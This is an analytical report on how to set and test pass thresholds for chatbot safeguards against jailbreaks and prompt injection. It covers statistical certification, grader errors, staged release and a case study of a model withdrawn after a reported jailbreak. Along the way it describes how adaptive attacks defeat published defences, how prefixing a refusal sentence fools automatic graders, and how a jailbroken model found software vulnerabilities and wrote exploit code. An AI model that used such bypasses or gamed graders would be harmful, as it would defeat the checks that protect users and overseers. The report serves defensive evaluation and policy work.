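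*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of known attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The 1% was accurate for the fixed list, so running more attacks from that list would only have made the estimate more precise.

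*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller but still serious gap. The best defences against fixed attacks had low failure rates on those attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against the same defences up to 50% of the time.

Recruiting 299 attackers instead of drawing 15,000 attacks from a list solves part of this problem, since people adapt. The bound then applies to attackers like the ones recruited, so it is too low if real attackers are more skilled or share a universal jailbreak. The body should therefore pair the statistical test with an open-ended search by experts, under a separate rule such as "fail if the team finds a universal jailbreak within 200 hours".

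### Two proposals for certification

#### PROSAC: the worst settings of a known attack

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes some of the attacker's choices in a statistical test for image classifiers. It defines a model as (α, ζ)-safe if the test has at most a probability ζ of passing it when the true share of images on which attacks succeed is above α. The experiments use an α of 10% and a ζ of 5%.

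The tester first fixes the type of attack and the attack budget. An attack also has settings, such as the number of steps and their size, and a real attacker would choose the most damaging ones. The tester attacks a calibration set, 1,000 images that played no part in training, and calculates a p-value for each combination of settings λ. The p-value is an upper limit on the chance of seeing so few successes if the true rate were above α. The model passes if

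max over λ of p(λ) ≤ ζ

Because the model must pass at every setting, testing more settings can't make passing easier. Testing them all would be slow, so an optimisation algorithm searches for the most damaging ones. Under the published formula, a model passes if attacks using these settings succeed on no more than about 80 of the 1,000 images (8%), about 2 percentage points below the 10% limit.

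The certificate covers one type of attack at one budget, so it gives no assurance against new types of attack. It also counts an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the unaltered image correctly. A classifier that got every image wrong would have an attack success rate of zero and pass, so the threshold needs a separate minimum for ordinary accuracy. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they control only the chance of passing an unsafe model, so their test may fail many safe ones.

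#### Levy and Perl: a public limit and random disturbances

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's procedure, a public authority sets the maximum acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs that the system must handle. In the second, a tester adds random disturbances to sample images and records the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error, even if none occurred during testing. The tester then averages the results over many images and adds a safety margin to get an upper bound on the failure probability. The system passes if this bound is within the authority's limit.

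Their example is a camera for automatic emergency braking, with aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. It divides the limit among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. This is a proof of concept and includes no measured failure rate. The safety margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

n = ln(1/error) ÷ (2 × margin²)

samples. For a margin of one in a billion and an error of 1%, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. The bell curve doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody can check its shape that far from the centre. In one comparison with exact results, the method's estimates were off by up to 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a limit of 5%, but it is 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion.

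A more basic objection for adversarial robustness is that the disturbances are random. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks, and they warn that random sampling may miss a narrow weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified. Attackers search for such weaknesses. The certificate could help a provider show resilience to errors and faults under Article 15(4), but not resistance to attack under Article 15(5).

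These proposals can be combined. A public authority could set the limit, as Levy and Perl suggest, along with the attack budget and confidence level. A PROSAC-style test could then check image classifiers against several strong attacks. The authority could do the same for chatbots, but the tester would still need to recruit people to attack them, because nobody can list the settings of a human attacker.

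### Errors in grading

With 15,000 answers to judge, most testers use automatic graders. In a test that allows no successes, a success the grader misses counts as a clean result. If the grader catches a share s of the successes, the tester needs about 1/s times as many attempts.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 answers. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models following a short instruction. The last column of the table applies the results to the $1 million example.

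| Grader | Real successes it caught | Flagged answers that were real successes | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 15,300 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 23,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 85,700 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 253,000 |

Larger models with better instructions would probably catch more harmful answers, and Gao tested no commercial models. But extra attempts don't fix one weakness of the general-purpose graders. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. A chatbot that apologised and then helped anyway could therefore score better without being safer.

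A grader that flags 1% of harmless answers will produce about 150 false alarms in 15,000 attempts, enough to fail even a perfect system. People therefore have to check every flagged answer. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many successful attacks the grader missed.

A panel of automatic graders can't replace these human checks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four graders with 6,642 human labels and finds their accuracy close to chance. On some types of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The labelled answers were harder to grade than average, since another automatic grader had already flagged all of them, but whether a system passes often depends on such disputed answers.

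A tester can also correct the overall rate for known grading errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that, applied to attacks, becomes

true rate = (share flagged + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of real successes that the grader flags and q₀ is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. If q₁ is 90%, q₀ is 95% and the grader flags 10% of answers, the true rate is about 5.9%.

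Testers have to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers narrow the estimate only to a range 10 percentage points wide. That is precise enough to distinguish 10% from 40%, but not to test against a 1% limit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that testers need to justify applying one set of labels to several models, because a grader may be accurate on one model's answers and poor on another's.

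### Retakes and public tests

A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a properly designed test. If the developer can take ten such tests with fresh samples and submit the best result, the chance rises to 40%. To prevent this, the body can fix the number of tries in advance and divide the 5% among them. With five tries, each has to meet 99% confidence, which takes 459 attackers without a success instead of 299.

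A system that is fixed partway through a test needs a new full test. Suppose the 200th attacker succeeds, the developer blocks that attack, and the tester carries on from 201 to 299. Neither version has faced all 299 attackers. The fix may also stop one wording of the attack but not similar ones.

Reusing a public test makes its results unreliable, because the developer can train the system on the test requests. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of evaluating defences on fixed sets of published jailbreaks. A developer who blocks every jailbreak in such a set will get a perfect score, but a confidence interval for that score will be misleading because the set is no longer a random sample of possible attacks. Each official test therefore needs new requests.

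### How far the pass mark should be from the limit

Laboratories that check physical products face a similar problem, because every measurement has some error. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), as quoted by Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission, distinguish the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. The testing company TÜV Rheinland warns that without a guard band, a product measured exactly at the limit may have a 50% chance of being outside it.

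Attack tests without a guard band are just as lenient. Suppose the limit on attackers' success rate is 1%, and a system passes if no more than 5 of 500 attackers succeed. A system with a true rate of 1% passes 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1.5% passes 24% of the time.

An exact binomial bound builds in a guard band for sampling error. For a limit of 1%, the test that allows 3 successes among 773 attackers has a pass mark of 0.39%. With 1,693 attackers, the pass mark rises to 0.59%, so a developer can get a more lenient pass mark by running a larger test. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) describes how to choose acceptance limits that balance the consumer's risk against the producer's.

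The body has to allow for other errors separately. Suppose the graders catch 80% of real successes. A true rate of 1% would then appear as 0.8%, so the tester should use 0.8% as the limit. Suppose also that in earlier tests, a fresh team of experts succeeded twice as often as the standard attackers. Halving the limit to allow for this gives 0.4%. A test that allows no successes then needs 748 attackers and a total of 37,400 attempts, two and a half times the original number.

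The factor of two is invented, and in practice it would be the least reliable number in the calculation. A tester can estimate it only by comparing the standard attackers with better ones, and attackers may improve after the test. A guard band also can't make up for leaving out adaptive attacks. Where adapting the attack raised the success rate from 1% to more than 95%, even a pass mark at a tenth of the limit would have been far too lenient.

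## Setting a threshold before there is deployment data

A tester can show that at most 1% of attackers succeed, but the 1% threshold was calculated from estimates. In the $1 million example, the estimates were 1,000 serious attackers a year, one harm for every 100 bypasses and $10 million per harm. Before release, nobody has measured any of these for the new system. Deployment will supply some of the figures within weeks but may never supply others.

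| Unknown before release | What deployment shows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How many people attack | Suspicious accounts, within weeks | Attackers whom the monitoring misses |
| How skilled and persistent they are | Attempts per account, and whether people adapt after a refusal | Whether one person holds several accounts |
| How fast a working attack spreads | The same prompt appearing in many accounts | Private sharing before anyone notices |
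| How often a bypass leads to harm | Frauds and other common harms that victims report | Weapons projects, which may take years |
| How bad the harm is | The usual loss from common harms | The size of the rarest disasters |

The rate of rare catastrophes is the clearest example of what deployment won't reveal. By the rule of three, T years without a disaster show only that the true rate is below about 3/T a year. One year without a disaster is compatible with a rate of almost three a year, and it would take 300 such years to support a limit of one per century. Self-driving car engineers have the same difficulty, and *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to demonstrate the rate of rare catastrophic events by mileage alone.

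Learning about even a moderately common harm this way can be expensive. If 1% of bypasses lead to harm, the developer has to allow about 300 bypasses to see three cases of harm. At $10 million each, those cases cost $30 million.

### Choosing within a hundredfold range

Suppose the number of serious attackers could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 a year, and the other estimates stay as they were. If N people attack and a share q of them succeed, the expected yearly loss is

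N × q × 0.01 × $10 million = N × q × $100,000

To keep this within $1 million, q can be at most 10/N. The limit is therefore 10% for 100 attackers and 0.1% for 10,000.

A compromise of 1,000 attackers, ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one, gives a limit of 1%, which is too lenient if the aim is to limit the expected loss. The loss rises in proportion to the number of attackers, so the expected loss depends on the average number, and the high end of the range raises that average more than the low end lowers it. If the true number is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 10,000, it is as likely to be below 1,000 as above it, but its average is about 2,150.

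| Basis for the limit | Attackers assumed | Limit | Expected loss a year | Chance of more attackers than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000 | 1% | $2.15 million | 50% |
| Average | 2,150 | 0.47% | $1 million | 33% |
| 95th percentile | 7,940 | 0.13% | $0.27 million | 5% |
| Top of the range | 10,000 | 0.1% | $0.22 million | None |

The average is right for harms that recur and that someone can compensate, such as fraud, because good years can offset bad ones. If the responsible body wants to be fairly sure of staying within $1 million, it should use the 95th percentile. For irreversible harm, it should use the top of the range.

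A more cautious limit makes testing more expensive because it requires more attackers. A test in which no attacker may succeed needs 299 attackers for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. At the lower limit, a developer may find it cheaper to pay for better evidence about how many real attackers there are.

### Asking experts

When there is no data, most bodies ask experts. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), answering in these four steps reduces overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again in private.

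In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the protocol to have nine cybersecurity experts estimate how AI systems of increasing ability would change ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the probability that each step of an attack would work. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no ceiling. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability.

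Murray and colleagues also tried language models in place of the experts. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. A developer that replaced its panel with a model could therefore set a more lenient threshold. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

Experts' forecasts about AI misuse can rarely be checked against results, but a trial by the nonprofit Active Site made this possible. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to building a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the share of novices who would complete all three tasks, and reported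 the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they know the work best. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but a body that recruits only subject experts is taking a risk. Lowering the experts' estimates wouldn't reliably correct them, because errors run in both directions. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

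The same forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers. Some of the narrowing was learning, but some may have been people moving towards the group, which makes a panel look more certain without making it more accurate.

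Averages can hide disagreement too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval measures uncertainty about the average, so surveying more experts would narrow it even if they disagreed as much as before.

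A body should therefore account for the full spread of expert estimates when it sets its threshold. Murray and colleagues do this by running the calculation many times, each time with all the figures from a single expert, and then pooling the results. This also preserves the links between an expert's estimates, such as when someone expects both many attackers and heavy damage.

### Bayesian networks

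A Bayesian network replaces one large guess with several smaller, linked ones. Each node represents a variable with a set of possible states, such as whether an email filter catches a message. Arrows between nodes have probabilities attached, so new evidence about one node changes the estimates for the others.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes such networks as a basis for thresholds. Its review of AI developers' own cyber thresholds found that they rely on words like "meaningful" and "significant" and generally lack probabilities.

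Jackson and colleagues give the example of a network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The network links variables such as the AI system's command of language and the strength of email filtering to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They present it as an illustration, showing how the variables connect without giving probabilities or deriving a numerical threshold.

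A small version with numbers shows how a threshold could come out of one. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written, against 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose email filters let 10% of messages through, and a share q of attackers get past the chatbot's safeguards and use its help. The chance that a message leads to a click is then

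0.10 × (0.54q + 0.12(1 − q))

If the body will tolerate clicks on 2% of messages, q can be at most 19%. That limit rises to 67% if filters let through only 5% of messages, and falls to 3% if they let through 15%. A chatbot's pass threshold can therefore depend heavily on defences that its developer doesn't control.

The network can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely cause. If 19% of attackers have the chatbot's help and an employee clicks on a link, the chance that the sender had such help is 51%. Investigators could check the model by comparing this figure with real cases.

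Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as if it were a small dataset whose size depends on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert expects 10% of people to click, and the body gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations, equivalent to 2 clicks from 20 people. If a trial then records 30 clicks from 100 people, the combined estimate is 32 in 120, or 27%. The opinion has less influence on the estimate as more data comes in.

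Readers can use these networks to see which number they dispute, but someone still has to supply the numbers. Murray and colleagues built nine networks with the numbers filled in but had to rely on sparse data, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Industry reports may also exaggerate the threats that their publishers sell protection against. A node with only two states leaves out partial help. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a network would have predicted later incidents from earlier data, but no dataset of intolerable outcomes exists for that check.

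### Red teams, earlier models and other crimes

Paid attackers provide the best early evidence about attackers' skill and persistence. Participants in Gray Swan's November contest averaged about 1,260 attempts each, or roughly 50 per model, which happens to match the assumption in the $1 million example. But a contest can't show how many people would attack without a prize and at some risk of arrest, or what they would do with the answers. An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret unless the developer records how many people tried for it and for how long.

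A developer's records from its previous model can fill part of that gap, since many of the same people will probably attack the next one. Their value depends on how similar the two situations are. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a case in which self-driving software moves to new operating conditions. The assessor starts 80% confident in the software. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, and more of them would hardly help. The limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including confidence that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones.

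For a chatbot, the number of people who attacked the previous model is probably a better guide to the new model than the share of bypasses that caused harm. A more capable model gives attackers more useful answers, so the old share will be too low. The new model may also attract attackers who found its predecessor useless.

Crime statistics can provide estimates of what common harms cost. Jackson and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 that show 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar deception, with losses of over $70 million. That is about $360 per complaint, although many victims never file one.

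For harms with almost no record, analysts use rates from related crimes. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a group of up to five. To estimate how often a capable attacker would overcome practical obstacles, the report uses attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of 581 recorded attempts, 263 succeeded (45%). Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded (21%). The choice of comparison group changes this input by a factor of two, and both figures are probably too high because failed attempts often go unrecorded.

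Righetti's overall estimate is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. It rises to 1.0% if AI systems give novices a specified amount of help with laboratory work and planning and nobody adds safeguards. The 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of about 85, and any threshold based on that figure would be just as uncertain. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave a similar median of 0.6%, but they had seen Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts about human-caused epidemics of any origin that kill 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year under several hypothetical AI capabilities. The two studies' estimates of the increase, roughly five- to sevenfold,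 differ less than individual forecasters' estimates of the level of risk.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the assessor's beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior usually has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method takes every prior consistent with those beliefs, updates each one with the same evidence, and reports the most pessimistic result.

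Suppose the limit is 1% of attackers, and the assessor's only belief is a confidence θ that the true rate is 0.1% or lower. The least favourable prior puts all of that confidence at exactly 0.1% and all of the remaining doubt just above 1%, where a failing system is hardest to tell from a sound one. If n independent attackers then all fail, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

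θ × 0.999ⁿ ÷ [θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ]

The table gives the number of attackers who must all fail before this reaches 95%.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 0.1% | Attackers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 20% | 479 |

The standard test requires 299 attackers regardless of prior beliefs. Under the conservative method, a developer can use fewer than 299 if it has strong earlier evidence, but must use more if it has little.

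The method assumes the worst only about what the assessor leaves unspecified, and it accepts the stated belief without testing it. A system whose true rate is exactly 1% has a 43% chance of surviving 83 attackers. A developer who chooses θ can make the test lenient by claiming 90%. An independent assessor should choose θ before the test and be required to defend the choice with evidence, such as results from a similar system.

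Passing many tests is weaker evidence of robustness if the tests are not independent. A red team that repeats one failed attack 10,000 times, for example, learns little after the first few attempts. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the conservative approach to assessors who are unsure of the statistical model itself, including whether tests are independent. A very long run of clean results can eventually lower these assessors' confidence, because it may mean that the tests all resemble one another.

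The same reasoning can narrow the hundredfold range for the number of attackers. Suppose the body can defend only two statements: there is a 90% chance of at most 3,000 attackers, and there are certainly no more than 10,000. The least favourable average is

0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 3,700

which gives a limit of 0.27%. That is stricter than the 0.47% from the smooth distribution, but it doesn't depend on a curve that nobody can justify.

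### A provisional line and a staged release

A body that can't defend even those two statements can start with a provisional threshold based on what the best systems achieve. This gives it a number quickly but leaves out the risk estimate. Provisional thresholds also tend to stay in place, as Android's 7% limit on fakes has, so they should have an expiry date from the start.

The body can make up for the missing risk estimate by limiting exposure. Suppose the best safeguards let 2% of attackers succeed. The loss stays within $1 million as long as there are no more than 500 attackers a year. If full release could attract up to 10,000, and attackers are the same share of users at any scale, the developer can open the system to 5% of its eventual users.

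That first stage also produces data. Suppose monitoring finds 20 serious attackers in three months. Scaled up to a full year and all users, that is 1,600 attackers, with a 95% range of about 980 to 2,470. The top of the range is now 2.5 times the bottom, down from 100 times. Using the top of the range, the limit for full release rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The developer can either improve its safeguards from 2% to 0.4% and release fully, or keep them as they are and expand to 20% of users.

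*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". Each stage of deployment is based on a conservative prediction of safe operation over a limited period ahead, and the prediction improves as safe experience accumulates. For example, if an assessor is 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, then after any accident-free period, the chance that the next period of the same length will also be accident-free is at least 97%. Each stage can then be as long as all the earlier stages combined.

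Chatbot developers can't apply that result directly, because nobody can credibly be 90% sure that a chatbot has no jailbreak. Without that belief, a first stage without failures supports a much weaker prediction about the next stage.

Early counts of attackers can also be too low. If monitoring catches only half of the attackers, the upper estimate doubles to about 4,900 and the limit falls to 0.2%. Some attackers may wait until the system is well known, and a jailbreak that took the whole first stage to find can reach thousands of people in the next. Selected partners, like those who first received Mythos Preview, can find bugs and needless refusals, but few of them will be attackers. A random sample of ordinary users would reveal more about misuse, but releasing the system to them would carry more risk.

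A staged release suits fraud, spam and other harms that are frequent and limited in size, but it works badly for catastrophes. A stage with 5% of the attackers carries roughly 5% of the yearly risk, and if nothing happens, the developer has learned almost nothing about how often a bypass leads to disaster. For catastrophic harms, trials like Active Site's provide better data because they measure one step toward the harm without anyone causing it.

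## Revising the threshold after release

A test result describes a system on the day of the test, and a good result can go out of date within months. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of finding jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. These were different companies' models, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

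New information after release can show that a system no longer meets its threshold, or that the threshold was wrong. In the $1 million example, assuming 1,000 attackers a year gave a limit of 1%. A new jailbreak might raise the share who succeed from 0.8% to 5%, which is above the limit. If monitoring instead shows that there are 2,000 attackers a year, the limit falls to 0.5%, and the system fails at 0.8% even though it hasn't changed.

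### What to watch

Clymer and colleagues, whose safety case for a chatbot supplied the uplift model, also cover the period after release. They want the red team to keep attacking the live system, for months at a time if necessary, and to watch social media for new jailbreaks. Their hypothetical developer pays a bounty for reported jailbreaks and buys others on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. The novices in the example have up to $30,000, so a jailbreak on sale for $5,000 is a warning even if nobody has used it yet.

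Jailbreaks of competitors' models matter too, because a technique that works on one model may work on another. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, which may include jailbreaks. A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak should try the technique on its own system the same day.

The number of bounty reports is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people are looking and whether they trust the process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. If they are right, a month without reports is weak evidence of robustness. A trigger should therefore depend on what reports demonstrate rather than how many arrive.

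For harms that victims report, even a few incidents can be informative. The threshold in the $1 million example allows one harm every ten years. A system at that limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one harm in its first year, but only a 0.5% chance of causing two or more. One confirmed case in that year should start a review, and two are strong evidence that an estimate was wrong. For catastrophes, the body can't wait for a first case, so it has to act on new bypasses alone.

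The body also needs to watch what other tools can do. If a free program starts to offer the same dangerous help, a bypass adds less harm than before, even though nobody has fixed it. Deciding whether to relax the threshold in that case is harder than responding to any of the other signals, and it is the central question in the argument over Anthropic's severity scale.

### Fixing the response in advance

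Under Clymer and colleagues' rules, the developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps evaluating the safeguards during deployment, and corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. It can do this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead, allowing for the possibility that the safeguards suddenly stop working, and uses the forecast to make corrections before the risk passes the limit. It also retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The month's lead time is for problems that this routine retraining doesn't solve.

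Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. It is well within the three months their simulation allows, but the simulation assumes that a new universal jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt to cause harm or when they start. A widely reported jailbreak would probably attract more attackers, so three months may be optimistic. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that developers practise their response before release, which would show whether a month is realistic.

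For frequent harms, the body can calculate a deadline from the tolerable loss:

days allowed = 365 × loss held in reserve ÷ extra loss per year while the bypass works

Suppose the chatbot in the $1 million example passed its test with 0.5% of attackers succeeding. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, which leaves $500,000 in reserve. If a bypass lets 5% succeed, the expected loss rises by $4.5 million a year, and the reserve lasts about 41 days.

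| Share of attackers who succeed with the new bypass | Extra loss per year | Days until the reserve is gone | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.5 million | 122 | Fix it in the next scheduled update |
| 5% | $4.5 million | 41 | Fix it and retest within a month |
| 20% | $19.5 million | 9 | Switch off the affected function until the fix passes a test |
| 100% | $99.5 million | 1.8 | Close general access if a patch fails within a day |

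The reserve has to cover every emergency in the year, so a developer that expects several should shorten each deadline. Each deadline runs from when attackers get the bypass, so if a jailbreak circulates for a week before the developer notices, a nine-day deadline leaves two days.

To place a new bypass in the table, the developer needs a quick estimate of what share of attackers could use it. The developer can start by giving the technique to ten people with the attackers' level of skill. If all ten succeed, the true success rate among people at that level is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. The developer then multiplies that rate by the proportion of attackers likely to obtain the technique, which is close to zero if one researcher reported it privately and close to one if it was posted on a popular forum.

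This calculation suits fraud better than weapons, because a patch can't take back answers that attackers already have, and one of those answers may cause harm years later. For severe harms, the rule should be to close access first and reopen it once tests show that the bypass is minor or fixed.

The rule also needs a default for missed deadlines. If access closes automatically unless a named person signs an exception, a developer can't extend the deadline just by continuing to discuss the problem. Setting this default before release matters because withdrawing the system becomes harder as more customers depend on it.

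### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the withdrawal of a leading model because of a reported jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls this the first time the government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. On 12 June, the government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using them. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

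The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The model had been available for three days before going offline for nearly three weeks.

#### A dispute about severity

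The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the reported jailbreak was. CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, quotes Anthropic as describing "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which the company had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A credible source is good evidence that a jailbreak exists, but it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do.

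Anthropic later tested other models and reports that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the hacking ability that sets Mythos 5 apart.

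If that is right, the withdrawal prevented little harm from this bypass. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, though it says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't easily check this. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

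The government's action is easier to defend as a precaution. Anthropic says it made its comparisons after the order, and a technique that unlocks one blocked function may unlock others. A short suspension while experts test that possibility is reasonable for a model with exceptional hacking ability. But this argument supports a suspension of only a few days, because running the reported requests on eight other models should not take long if the list is already settled.

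#### No agreed line for withdrawal

Anthropic writes that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak, and that developers have none for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first.

The existence of a jailbreak evidently did not by itself make Fable 5 unacceptable to deploy. CNAS notes that the model card reports a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, which developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic still considered the model fit for release, but a different jailbreak led to its withdrawal three days after launch.

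The response times were no better justified. Under Clymer and colleagues' one-month rule, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online while it trained a new filter, which it finished within 18 days of the order. The government allowed three days at most. CNAS reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The table of deadlines calls for no emergency response to a bypass that adds no harm, and for action in under two days if a bypass gives every attacker expert help. The right deadline therefore depended on the jailbreak's severity, which was in dispute.

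The remedy didn't match the danger well either, because an export control distinguishes users by nationality, while the safeguards were meant to stop criminals of any nationality. CNAS lists a more graduated set of responses: a patch, a broader correction to the safeguards, access only for people with verified identities, and full withdrawal. It also recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and assess their severity.

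#### The wider safety margin

Anthropic's filters deliberately block some requests that the company believes are harmless. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin." At launch, Anthropic had already set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the Amazon bypass falls within that margin.

A wide margin affects how testers should count successful attacks. Suppose a narrow filter lets through 10 bypasses, all dangerous, and a wider one lets through 30, of which 25 reach only harmless answers in the margin. The wider filter lets through half as many dangerous answers, but looks three times worse if testers count every bypass. For the pass threshold, testers should therefore count a bypass only if the attacker gets something harmful, or set a separate limit for bypasses that stay within the margin.

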